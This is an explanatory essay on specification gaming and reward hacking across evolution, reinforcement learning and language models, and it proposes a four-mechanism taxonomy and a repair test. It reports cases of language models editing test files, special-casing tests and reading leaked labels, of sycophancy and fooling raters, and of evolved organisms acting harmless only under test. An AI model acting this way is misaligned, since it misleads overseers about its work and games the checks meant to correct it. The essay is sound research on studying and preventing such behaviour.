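# How Optimizers Game Their Objectives: Mechanisms in Evolution, Reinforcement Learning and Language Models

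## What is specification gaming, and what are the three kinds of optimizer?

Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well on a stated objective without achieving what the person who set it intended. For example, a student might copy a classmate's homework and get good marks without learning the material. In computing, the term covers programs that search for high scores and reach them in ways their designers didn't intend. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, a post from the AI laboratory DeepMind, gave the term its standard definition and illustrated it with a robot arm. The designers wanted the arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm learned to turn the red block upside down, which also raised the bottom face and was easier than lifting the block and placing it on the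 blue one.

An optimizer is any process that proposes candidates, scores them and favours the high scorers. A candidate is whatever gets scored, such as an evolved creature, an agent's behaviour, a program or a written answer. The proxy score is the number the process actually raises, as distinct from the intended value, which is what the designer cares about. For the robot arm, the proxy score was a height and the intended value was a stack of two blocks.

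Krakovna and colleagues argue that gaming comes from misspecifying the task, not from a flaw in the learning algorithm. For someone who builds learning algorithms, the flipped block is even good news, since the algorithm found a new way to raise its reward. They use "task specification" broadly, to cover the training environment, the main reward and any extra rewards along the way, such as the points that kept a boat in a racing game circling instead of finishing. A simulated walker that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground also counts, because its designer had made a false assumption about the simulator's physics. Under such a broad definition, their claim is close to true by definition, since whatever goes wrong, some assumption of the designer's was false. The claim still matters in practice, because it means that a better algorithm won't help and may hurt. A strong algorithm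 can find an intricate unintended solution that a weaker one would have missed.

Whether a solution counts as gaming or ingenuity is partly a matter of judgement. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, surprised human experts with a move against Lee Sedol, but nobody calls that gaming, because the goal was to win. Krakovna and colleagues concede that they have no objective way to distinguish gaming from ingenuity. Krakovna's earlier catalogue, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, is limited to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". It includes both evolutionary algorithms that game a fitness function and reinforcement learning agents that hack a reward.

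### One cycle of each optimizer

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates, each one a data structure that serves as a genome. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the candidates are controllers for a legged robot. The program runs every controller and scores it with a fitness function, which here is the distance the robot travels before it falls. The program then keeps the controllers that went farthest, copies or combines them, makes random changes to the copies and runs the new batch. Nothing in this loop checks whether the robot walks, so a controller that covered the same distance some other way would leave just as many descendants.

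Some experiments have no fitness function. In these, digital organisms compete for processor time or storage space, and those that copy themselves persist. Reproduction serves as the proxy score, and researchers express what they intend only through the rules of the simulated world.

Reinforcement learning works on a policy, which is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, explains it with a thermostat that must hold a room at 70°F. At each step the thermostat reads the temperature, turns the heater on or off, and receives a reward of 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first it switches at random and the temperature swings wildly. After each round of experience the algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions which led to reward become more likely, and over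 many rounds it settles on heating when the room is cold. Formally, the algorithm looks for the policy π that maximizes the expected sum of rewards,

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

where $r(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $T$ is the number of steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The designer's wishes enter through $r$ and through the environment that produces the states, and nowhere else.

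A language model, by contrast, starts with pretraining, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next word or word fragment well across a huge body of text. The algorithm does not optimize for usefulness. When Lambert gives Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model that has only been pretrained, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it continues with George W. Bush and then a jumble of loosely related facts like those common on web pages.

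Reinforcement learning comes next, in one of two main forms. The first, training on human ratings, follows a recipe that goes back to OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022. Developers first fine-tune the model on roughly 10,000 examples of questions with good answers. People then compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Finally, the language model answers a large set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score is a prediction of what people would prefer, and their preference is itself a proxy for the quality of the answer.

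The setting is simpler than the thermostat's in one respect. A whole answer usually counts as a single action with a single reward, and it has no effect on which prompt comes next. Training also begins from a competent model instead of a random policy, and developers don't want to wreck that competence. They therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r_\theta\right]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right).$$

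Here $r_\theta$ is the reward model's score, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this stage, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the trained model's output probabilities differ from those of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. A small β lets the optimizer change the model more to raise the score.

The other form replaces ratings with automatic checks, such as whether an answer matches the known solution or a program passes its tests. Lambert and his colleagues named this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in late 2024, when it was a small final stage on about 10,000 prompts. It has grown quickly since. DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that made the method famous, used about 147,000 GPU-hours for it, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining. By 2026, single experiments on how the method scales could use up to 100,000 GPU-hours. Flattery is less likely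 to work on an automatic check than on a person, but the check is still a proxy because it verifies only what it covers.

### Three meanings of "language-model optimizer"

Training is the obvious meaning. It changes the weights, so whatever it finds stays in the model and turns up in later conversations.

Best-of-n sampling does not change the model's weights. A program draws n answers from the model to the same prompt, scores each with a reward model and returns the highest scorer. This is selection without inheritance, but it can still game a score. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item. If proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they assume, the winner's expected score is n/(n+1), or 0.5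 for one sample, 0.9 for nine and 0.99 for ninety-nine. The expected proxy score always rises with n, but so does the chance that the winner's score overstates its quality. Past some value of n, which they call the hacking threshold, true quality can fall while the proxy score keeps rising. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites experiments from 2023 in which performance rose and then fell in this way.

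Khalaf and colleagues call the pattern inevitable, which slightly overstates their theorem. They prove that, under conditions that best-of-n meets, expected true quality either improves throughout, declines from the first step, or reverses direction exactly once. The outcome depends on how the proxy and true quality diverge among the top scorers. If a program also hands the winners back to the model and asks for variations, the result is hybrid search, which is evolutionary selection over candidates that a language model writes.

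The third kind of optimizer is a language model reasoning within a single prompt. An agent, meaning a language model that can run commands and use tools, may try several approaches to a task, test each and keep the best in one session, without an outside program choosing between them. In one classification task from *BAITBENCH* (2026), a set of machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, the data contained no real pattern. Agents frequently read the correct labels in the test set and used them to score candidate models or to search over combinations of models. They proposed candidates, scored them and favoured the best within the session, and the language model's weights did not change.

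### Rewarded cheats and in-prompt gaming

Writers commonly use "reward hacking" for two things that can occur separately. One is a behaviour that training rewarded although the developers would not have wanted it to. The other is in-prompt gaming, where a model cheats on a task described in its prompt, whether or not training ever rewarded that cheat.

Gaming the training reward and cheating on the task often coincide. In *Right in the Right Way* (2026), training on automatic checks led a language model to edit the test file instead of solving the arithmetic puzzles it had been given. Editing the tests raised the training reward and was also a way of cheating on the puzzles.

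OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a rewarded quirk that involved no cheating. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The company traced the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, this signal tended to score answers with creature words higher than answers to the same problem without them. Nobody had intended this effect, but the creature words didn't fake a result or pass a test, and users still got answers to their questions.

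Getting a model to cheat without rewarding any cheating takes a more contrived experiment. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* describes one in which GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, received coding problems with one incorrect test case each. A program could pass every test only by treating that input as a special case. When a system prompt urged the model to pass the tests even by special-casing, it special-cased 28% of the time. The experimenters discarded those answers, checked the rest by hand, and fine-tuned the model on 146 honest solutions with the urging prompt removed. On new problems of the same kind, the model then cheated more often than before fine-tuning.

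The reasoning that came with the honest answers probably caused the increase in cheating. Half of it mentioned the test cases, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. When the experimenters kept the urging prompt in place during fine-tuning, cheating fell. However, they did not test the explanation by training on the answers alone, without the reasoning. The same data also reduced cheating in GPT-4.1, which cheated a great deal to begin with. The experimenters say this effect is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today, but the experiment does show that training on honest answers can increase cheating.

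Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, reached a similar result with a different method. They further trained pretrained models on invented documents that described Claude, Anthropic's model, as prone to reward hacking but contained no demonstrations of it. In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% before any reinforcement learning. Documents that described Claude as never hacking lowered it to 3.5%. The results are preliminary, and some of the criteria were loose (one was whether the model had used pretentious language). One model size showed no increase, and realistic further training removed nearly all of the most harmful effects.

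These cases cast some doubt on the claim that the specification is always to blame. OpenAI applied its faulty reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. The reward explains where the habit came from, but the habit spread because of how reinforcement learning generalizes, and later training on the model's own outputs contributed. With GPT-4o-mini, every final answer in the training data was one the experimenters wanted. One could still blame the specification by saying that they failed to specify the reasoning, but then "specification" would mean everything that shapes the model. Cheating on a test therefore does not prove that a model's training rewarded cheating, and repairing the reward may not stop the cheating.

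### Spontaneous and elicited cases

Evidence of gaming also differs in how it was found. Spontaneous cases arose in work not designed to look for gaming, while elicited cases come from tests built to allow or provoke it.

The goblins were spontaneous, and so was the behavior in the stories about evolution that Lehman and colleagues gathered. They put out a call on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes. These cases show that gaming happens without anyone trying to elicit it. We can't use them to estimate how often it happens, because nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd occurred, and Lehman and colleagues themselves describe the collection as "greatest hits". Plenty of other cases must have gone unreported, since researchers who get this kind of result tend to fix the bug and move on.

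Tests that elicit cheating have a known number of attempts, so researchers can calculate how often a model cheats, but the setting is artificial. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. This makes cheating easy to identify, because an honest agent cannot pass. The games in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) can be won fairly, but the agent can also reach a hidden solution and an exploitable bug. Most of the models cheated more often when the games were made harder by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle or adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi. The measured rate of cheating therefore depends on the test's settings as well as the model.

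The measured rate of reward hacking also depends on the rules judges follow. In *BAITBENCH*, judges classified the final submission as reward hacking in 57.1% of their decisions across all models, tasks and prompts. The rate was only 16.3% for the task with no real pattern in its data, although agents frequently read the test labels there. The judges had instructions not to count reading the labels as hacking if the submitted solution showed no trace of the leak and performed near chance on held-out data. A stricter rule would have raised the rate even if the agents had behaved the same way.

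## How can the mechanisms of gaming be told apart?

A candidate reaches its score through a chain of steps, and gaming can enter at any of them. The candidate x acts in a world T, which may be a physics simulator, a video game or an ordinary computer, and T(x) is what happens there. An instrument M, such as a test log, a camera or a position counter, makes a record of the outcome. An objective f, which is a rule or formula, turns the record into the proxy score:

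$$S(x)=f\bigl(M(T(x))\bigr).$$

If a person does the scoring, a judge h replaces f, and a reward model can in turn replace h. For the legged robot, x is the controller, T is the simulated ground and gravity, M is the code that records where the robot fell, and f is the distance from the start.

Each of the four mechanisms corresponds to a fault at one link. In a simulator exploit, T behaves differently from how its designer intended, as with the walker that slid along the ground with its legs hooked together. In an objective loophole, T and M work as designed but f omits part of the intent. When the Lego block was flipped, for example, the height reading was accurate and the block really had turned over. In measurement tampering, the candidate changes M, or the data that M and f rely on. The language model that edited its test file did this, and rewriting the code of f would also count. In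 rater exploitation, h approves of something that h would reject if better informed. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead hovered between the object and the camera, which the person watching took for a grasp.

The link that failed can't be identified from the size of an undeserved gain. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Fudan University, defines a "proxy gap" as the difference between an output's true value and the score it receives. Two outputs can have the same gap for unrelated reasons, and a fix for one may not work for the other.

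### The repair test

An investigator can find the faulty link by correcting one link at a time, so that it does what the designer believed it did, and scoring the same candidate again after each correction. If correcting a link removes the gain, that link identifies the mechanism.

Suppose a designer wants a program that sorts lists of whole numbers on a particular chip, and writes ten test lists. Four contain only positive numbers, and six mix positive and negative ones. The program wrongly puts negative numbers after positive ones, so it sorts only four of the ten lists correctly. Four versions of this program score ten out of ten, each under a different scoring arrangement.

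The simulator exploit arises when the tests run on a simulated copy of the chip. The program uses a comparison instruction that, on the real chip, treats negative numbers such as −3 as enormous positive ones. Because of a bug, the simulator's version takes the sign into account. All ten lists therefore come out sorted in the simulator, but only four would on the real chip. Fixing the bug lowers the score to four.

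In the objective loophole example, the simulated chip is accurate, but the test passes any output in which no number is smaller than the one before it. The program here discards the negative numbers and sorts the rest. (A real program returned an empty list.) The score falls to four when the designer also requires the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

In the measurement tampering case, the test compares each output with a file of correct answers that the program can edit. The program overwrites the answers with its own outputs, so they always match. Restoring the file and blocking the program's access to it lowers the score to four.

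In the last arrangement, a person reads the output. The program prints a note above each list claiming that the negative numbers are error codes and belong at the end. The reader believes the note and accepts all ten lists, but accepts only four after learning that the negative numbers are ordinary numbers.

In the example, each repair restores only one link. In practice, a designer can almost always add a clause to the objective that penalizes whatever the candidate did. For instance, a test could check the order of the output directly, which would make the overwritten answer file irrelevant, or a rule could deduct ten points for touching the file. If such clauses counted as corrections, every kind of gaming would be classified as an objective loophole. To prevent this, the definitions require checking first whether T and M behaved as designed, and blaming the objective only if they did.

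The candidate also has to stay fixed, because a new search after the repair may find a new exploit, which would keep the score high even though the diagnosis was correct. Sometimes the new search finds a real fix instead. *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013), a keynote talk, describes an early trial of GenProg, a program that evolves patches for faulty software and scores them by the number of tests they pass. The software was a small web server with a security hole in how it handled POST requests, which browsers use to send data. With five tests, GenProg's patch removed the POST function altogether. When the researchers added a sixth, GenProg produced a high-quality repair. The fault lay in the objective, since the original tests had accurately recorded everything they covered.

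Adding more tests can't make such an objective complete. *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective by GenProg's developers, points out that tests are partial by nature. One can always construct a program that satisfies a partial specification but not the full one, which nobody has written down. The repair test can locate the loophole that a particular candidate used, but it can't show that no others remain.

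It also can't establish that a gain was undeserved. That requires a view of the intended value, which is debatable in some of the examples from Le Goues and colleagues. One GenProg patch for openldap, a directory server, deleted a faulty loop that checked very large request tags. Unlike the developers' own fix, it also limited tags to 127, but openldap defines only 30 tags, so the two patches behave identically in practice. In another trial, a patch closed a security hole in a web server's PHP software but disabled single-character text replacement. The share of PHP requests with even slightly different results was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Someone who needs a severe hole closed overnight might call this a success, while someone who wants the full function back would call it gaming.

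Weimer suggests a quick check before any search begins, which is to ask whether a worthless program would pass the test, such as an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes. A test fails this check if it passes anything that finishes within ten seconds, or if it only looks for the absence of a particular error message. The check is good at exposing faults in M and f that a trivial program can reach. It is much less likely to expose a fault in T, which may take an elaborate candidate to trigger.

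### Four published classifications

Existing classifications of gaming differ. Lehman and colleagues claim only that their anecdotes "roughly clustered" into categories, two of which concern gaming. In misspecified fitness functions, the function rewards something other than what experimenters think it rewards. In unintended debugging, evolution exploits an unknown bug in software or hardware. Krakovna and colleagues list causes instead. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to Lehman's collection that covers more kinds of machine learning, distinguishes a flawed reward from an environment with too few constraints.

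Wang and colleagues sort reward hacking into four levels according to what the model exploits. The feature level covers surface traits of an answer, such as its length. The representation level covers shortcuts behind the answer, such as invented reasoning that leads to a correct result. At the evaluator level, the model manipulates whatever judges it, and at the environment level, it interferes with tools, logs, tests or observation channels.

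| Mechanism | Lehman and colleagues | Krakovna and colleagues | Dharna and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator exploit | Mostly unintended debugging | Simulator bugs | Weak environment | No separate class |
| Objective loophole | Misspecified fitness function | Poor reward shaping, or an incomplete description of the outcome | Mostly flawed reward | Feature and representation levels |
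| Measurement tampering | Misspecified fitness function | Reward tampering | No separate class | Environment level |
| Rater exploitation | No separate class | Errors in human feedback | Flawed reward | Spread over several levels |

Lehman's category of misspecified fitness functions merges the most mechanisms. It contains the sorting program that returned an empty list, which is a loophole, a program that deleted the answer files, which is tampering, and a case in which the physics model was wrong. In all three, the experimenters learned something about their own request. Grouping them on that basis makes sense for a collection about surprise, but the three faults need different repairs.

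The list from Krakovna and colleagues comes closest to the four mechanisms, but it separates badly chosen reward shaping from incomplete descriptions of the goal. Reward shaping means rewarding an agent for steps on the way to a goal, and badly chosen rewards can make some other behaviour bring more reward than reaching it. The Lego task is an example of an incomplete description, since a fuller one would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. The four mechanisms count both problems as objective loopholes, because in each case f rewards something that the designer did not want.

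Krakovna and colleagues also extend reward tampering to people. They imagine a traffic system that nudges its users towards destinations that are easier to reach. The users end up satisfied, and the system gets a high reward because it has changed what they want. This doesn't fit the definition of rater exploitation, which requires that the judge would reject the result if better informed. Users whose preferences have shifted may learn all the facts and still approve. The case is closer to tampering, because the system changes the judge h, which is part of the apparatus that determines its reward.

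Dharna and colleagues give a usual repair for each of their two categories, which is close to the repair test. A flawed reward generally requires changing what the agent is rewarded for, while a weak environment requires fixing bugs or adding missing constraints. They call the boundary "necessarily fuzzy" because the reward and the environment together specify the task. With only two categories, they also have to put the robot hand that fooled its human judge under flawed rewards, alongside agents that piled up points in video games.

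The survey by Wang and colleagues has no class for simulator bugs, probably because it covers language models and related systems, which mostly don't act in simulated physics. It also divides sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users whether or not they are right, into two kinds. Stock phrases such as "I agree with your perspective" are surface features, while an argument built to fit the user's beliefs, with the counterevidence left out, belongs to the representation level. In the chain, both are rater exploitation. The division still helps in choosing a remedy, since Wang and colleagues argue that simple penalties can remove the stock phrases but not the slanted arguments.

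Their environment level groups camera-angle tricks with rewritten tests. But the robot hand did not tamper with the camera, which accurately showed the view from its position. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth. This was rater exploitation, because better information was enough to change the judges' verdict. When a program has replaced the contents of an automatic test, more information about the program does not fix the test.

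Wang and colleagues also present their levels as an escalation, in which more capable models move from exploiting surface features to tampering with the environment. But GenProg, which makes random edits to code and has no representation of what a test is, evolved a program that deleted the answer files. The survey is about language models, so this example doesn't refute it, but it shows that tampering doesn't require much capability when the files are accessible.

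### Stacked atoms and sleeping programs

Some cases look ambiguous until one applies the rule of blaming the objective last. William Punch and a group of physicists used evolution to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, hoping to find something like the buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms, and the energy it calculated was the fitness function. Lehman and colleagues recount that the search put all the atoms at the same point in space.

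Lehman and colleagues treat this as a misspecified fitness function, because the physicists knew that atoms can't be stacked and the function left that out. The case is hard to classify because one piece of code served as both T and f. But low energy was a sensible objective, and the error was in the energy that the model assigned to an impossible arrangement. Correcting the model removes the gain, so this was a simulator exploit. Adding a minimum distance between atoms to the objective would also have removed the gain, but the energy model would have remained wrong.

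The physicists patched the model. The next search found solutions with excellent scores that broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. Judging the patch by the best score in the new search would have made it look like a failure, even though the stacked atoms no longer scored well.

Sources classify GenProg's sleeping programs differently. GenProg's fitness function limited how much processor time a program could use, because a faulty program may otherwise run forever. GenProg then produced programs that slept forever, which uses no processor time. Weimer lists these programs under sandboxing, the task of containing a program while it runs, while Lehman and colleagues put them under fitness functions. Weimer's sandboxing list also includes programs that killed the process that had launched them, and programs that emailed the developers so often that Amazon's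 cloud service suspected them of sending spam.

The instrument was accurate, since the programs really did use no processor time. The designers cared about whether a program would ever finish, but they measured a quantity that only usually goes along with that. Under the definitions, this is an objective loophole. It isn't tampering, because no program altered the meter or its readings. Measuring elapsed time instead would remove the gain by changing M, while banning the sleep command would remove it by changing what programs can do in T. The mechanism therefore can't be identified from which part the engineers changed.

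Another GenProg case fits the definitions less well. When a program ends, the operating system returns a number that encodes several facts about how it ended, and the test software has to separate them by shifting bits. PHP's test software and GenProg's wrapper around it handled the shifting differently, so a patch that made PHP crash every time counted as a pass. Weimer asked his audience whose "fault" this would be if it happened at a company.

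The nearest fit for this case is a simulator exploit, a category that includes gains from arithmetic that behaves differently than its designer intended. The fault lay in M, but the patch hadn't changed the testing software, so this was not tampering. It was not an objective loophole either, because the measurement did not work as its designers intended. For a robot in a physics simulator, the boundary between world and instrument is usually clear. But a software patch runs on the same computer as its tests, so where T stops and M starts is partly a matter of convention.

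### Organisms that played dead

Charles Ofria wanted to see how digital organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations. The organisms could also speed up their replication by performing certain tasks. To exclude that kind of improvement, he paused the system at every mutation and measured how fast the mutant replicated in a separate test environment. The system deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while and then started to rise.

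The test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to recognize these inputs and stop replicating when they appeared, so they looked harmless in the test and replicated quickly everywhere else. The apparatus correctly recorded that they were not replicating, so they had not tampered with the measurement. They exploited a difference between the test world and the world it was supposed to represent, which makes this a simulator exploit, with the test environment as the faulty T. If the test inputs had matched the normal ones, organisms that relied on recognizing them would have lost their advantage.

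Ofria made that correction, and it helped, but replication rates kept rising. The organisms now performed the speed-raising tasks at random. One that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of appearing slow in the test and surviving, after which it could replicate faster. The flaw was now the reliance on a single trial, rather than the test inputs. Ten independent trials would have let such an organism through only about once in a thousand times. The deletion rule was an objective loophole because it tested whether an organism was slow once, while Ofria cared about how fast it was in general.

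His final fix was to track replication rates along each line of descent and delete, in real time, any organism that would otherwise out-replicate its ancestors. Because he now measured the organisms in the environment where they lived, they no longer benefited from behaving differently during a test.

The experiment involved two mechanisms in succession, although the outcome was the same both times. Grouping them as a single case of "playing dead" makes sense when studying behaviour that differs between testing and ordinary life. The grouping also shows a resemblance to rater exploitation, in which a candidate also gives a misleading impression to whatever examines it. But the definitions limit rater exploitation to human judges and the models that stand in for them, so misleading an automatic test has to be classified as a different mechanism.

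### When several repairs would work

In some cases, the repair test gives no unique answer. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019), simulated agents learned to play hide-and-seek. The hiders received a team reward of 1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. Each episode lasted 240 time steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 96, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

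According to Dharna and colleagues, early versions of the playground had no edges. The hiders learned to grab a wall and run backwards forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers, so they always won. The researchers added walls around the playground and a penalty for leaving it. In the published experiment, the penalty was a reward of −10 for going too far outside an 18-metre square. Packt Hub, a technology news site, gives a milder version in which the hiders run off with a box, and only in rare cases. It attributes this to the missing penalty and doesn't mention walls.

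Either repair could remove the gain by itself. Solid walls stop the hiders from running away, and a large enough penalty for doing so outweighs the reward they earn by staying out of sight. The rule of blaming the objective last doesn't settle the matter either, because it depends on what "as designed" means. The program specified an endless plain and produced one, so in that sense T worked. If the designers had in mind a playground with edges, then T lacked something they meant it to have. Dharna and colleagues class the case as a weak environment because the researchers changed the environment as well as the reward, but they admit that it "could easily have gone" with the flawed rewards.

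Many gains from gaming depend on several conditions at once, and removing any one of them is enough to prevent the gain. Dharna and colleagues analyse an agent that learned to play the video game *Pokémon Red*. To encourage exploration, its developer rewarded it for every screen image sufficiently different from those it had seen before. The agent stayed in the starting town, where animated water, flowers and passing characters kept producing new images. This depended on a reward for novelty, an environment with random animations and an agent that received raw pixels. If the agent had received a description that only noted that flowers were present, the animations would not have counted as new. The developer raised the threshold for novelty because that was easy to do, but the reward was no more a cause than the animations were.

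The same goes for the boat that circled in *CoastRunners*. Dharna and colleagues suggest that the boat would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been in slightly different positions, or if the lagoon where it circled had not been there. One can still call this an objective loophole, because the game worked as its makers intended and only the use of its score as a reward was new. That classification depends on knowing what the makers intended, and a game sold to the public is better evidence of that than an unfinished playground in a laboratory.

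The opposite problem occurs when a candidate has two independent ways to get the same score. Suppose the sorting program runs on the simulated chip with the faulty comparison and also overwrites the answer file. If the designer only protects the file, the simulator still produces ten sorted lists. If the designer only fixes the simulator, the overwritten file still matches every output. The score falls to four only after both repairs, so a test that corrects one link at a time would miss both faults.

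## How do optimizers exploit errors in simulators and arithmetic?

A physics simulator approximates continuous motion in short time steps. At each step, it calculates the forces on every object and moves everything forward as if forces and speeds stayed constant until the next step, which makes the result slightly wrong. For ordinary movements, the errors are too small for a designer to notice in a few trial runs. But an optimizer tries thousands of movements, so if some strange movement turns the errors into speed or height, the optimizer has a good chance of finding it.

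### Free energy from a time step

A weight on a frictionless spring is the simplest example. Let x be the weight's distance from its resting position, v its velocity and ω its angular frequency, which is higher for a stiffer spring. Its acceleration is −ω²x. The explicit Euler method, the most basic way to simulate it, computes the new position and velocity from the old ones, with a time step of Δt:

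$$x_{n+1}=x_n+\Delta t\,v_n,\qquad v_{n+1}=v_n-\Delta t\,\omega^2 x_n.$$

The energy per unit of mass is $E=\tfrac12(v^2+\omega^2x^2)$. On a real frictionless spring it never changes. In the simulation, putting the two update rules into the formula for E makes the terms with xv cancel and leaves

$$E_{n+1}=\bigl(1+(\omega\,\Delta t)^2\bigr)E_n.$$

A plot of v against ωx shows why the energy can only grow. The true motion follows a circle, and a larger circle means more energy. The Euler method takes a straight step along the tangent, which always ends outside the circle.

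With ω = 10 per second, or about 1.6 swings a second, and Δt = 0.01 seconds, the energy grows by 1% a step. After 1,000 steps, or ten simulated seconds, the spring has about 21,000 times its original energy, and its top speed is about 145 times the original. A slower spring with ω = 1 gains only about 10% in the same ten seconds, which is easy to overlook. With ω = 20, the energy grows by a factor of about 10¹⁷.

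Shorter steps reduce the error but don't remove it. If Δt is halved for the spring with ω = 10, the energy still grows nearly 150-fold over ten seconds. Changing the order of the calculation works much better. If the program computes the new velocity first and uses it to move the weight, the energy fluctuates but stays within about 11% of its starting value.

In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks that drove their joints. As Lehman and colleagues recount, his simulator used simple Euler integration, which worked well for typical motion. When he selected for swimming, some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts so quickly that integration errors accumulated and propelled them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

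A rapidly twitching flipper resembles a spring with a high ω. The exact growth factor doesn't apply to Sims's creatures, because they had motors and moved through simulated water, but the errors in their simulation also grew with the speed of the motion. If a mutation made a flipper twitch a little faster, the creature swam a little farther and left more descendants.

When Sims selected for jumping, the creatures exploited a programming bug in the collision code. If the corners of two of a creature's own body parts touched in a certain way, the bug threw it into the air. Nobody knew about this bug until creatures exploited it, whereas the Euler method's error can be worked out in advance. Both are simulator exploits because the score accurately recorded what happened in the simulation, but the simulated physics was wrong.

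### Small bodies and enormous forces

Sims's swimmers exploited whatever errors the simulator made. In an experiment by Nick Cheney and colleagues, which Lehman and colleagues also describe, the candidates could make the errors larger. Cheney's team evolved soft robots built from small cells. To save computing time, the simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, and their lowest cells could sink into the ground during a long step before the simulator detected a collision. The physics engine then pushed those cells back out, which made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

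The energy came from the engine's upward push on the cell. Suppose this force grows with depth, as a spring's does, with stiffness k. A cell that jumps to depth d in one time step does no work against the force on the way down, but gains ½kd² of energy as the force pushes it back up. At a given speed, the depth a cell can reach in one step is proportional to the time step Δt, so doubling Δt quadruples the energy gained.

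The team increased the damping on contact with the ground, changed how the time step was calculated and raised the minimum size of a robot. The first two changes corrected the simulator. The third only excluded the bodies that had exposed the error and did not make the ground any harder to sink into.

Robert Feldt's aircraft brake failed because a number was too large to store. In 1997, Feldt was evolving software to stop planes landing on an aircraft carrier. A plane hooks onto a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the pressure on the drums. He expected a long search, but evolution almost immediately produced nearly perfect solutions, even for heavy bombers. Feldt could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he began to suspect the physics simulation.

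Computers store many numbers in a fixed amount of space. A 16-bit counter, for example, can go up to 65,535, and adding one more brings it back to 0. In Feldt's simulator, an enormous force on the hook could overflow in this way, and the program then recorded it as zero. That meant no stress on the plane, the cable or the pilot, so some of the worst possible brakes received a perfect score. Lehman and colleagues call this a floating-point overflow, but under the usual modern standard, a floating-point number that grows too large becomes infinity, not zero, so the program may have converted the force to a whole number.

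Small improvements would not have led to this solution, because the score gets worse as the force rises until overflow occurs. A large random change can jump past the overflow point.

Optimizers can also exploit faults outside the simulated physics, even in other people's programs, when those programs are part of the environment. For a class at the University of Texas in 1997, students wrote programs that played five-in-a-row on an infinitely large board. One entry was an evolved neural network that could choose squares extremely far away. It evolved to make such moves early because they won many games. The opposing programs expanded their internal boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

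### A million points in Q*bert

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, tested whether a simple evolution strategy from the 1970s could compete with newer methods at Atari games. In each round, their program made 798 noisy copies of a neural network with about 1.7 million weights, ran a game with each copy and moved the network towards a weighted average of the best 50. They trained three networks per game and tested each one 30 times, starting with up to 30 idle moves to vary the tests.

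In Q*bert, the player hops between platforms to complete a level. One of the three networks completed the first level and then hopped around seemingly at random. The game did not move on to the second level, but the platforms blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million before time ran out. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why. According to Lehman and colleagues, the previous record was around 24,000, and even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, were unaware of the bug.

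This network averaged 263,242 points with a standard deviation of 433,050, while the other two averaged about 16,700 and 5,100. Of its 30 tests, 22 ended with a low score, which would explain why the standard deviation is larger than the average. If the other eight games had brought a million points each and those 22 almost none, the average would be about 267,000 and the standard deviation about 442,000. Both are close to the published figures, so probably no single game scored near the average. The weights were the same in all 30 tests, and only the opening conditions differed. The exploit depended on a particular sequence of events that the network could not always reproduce.

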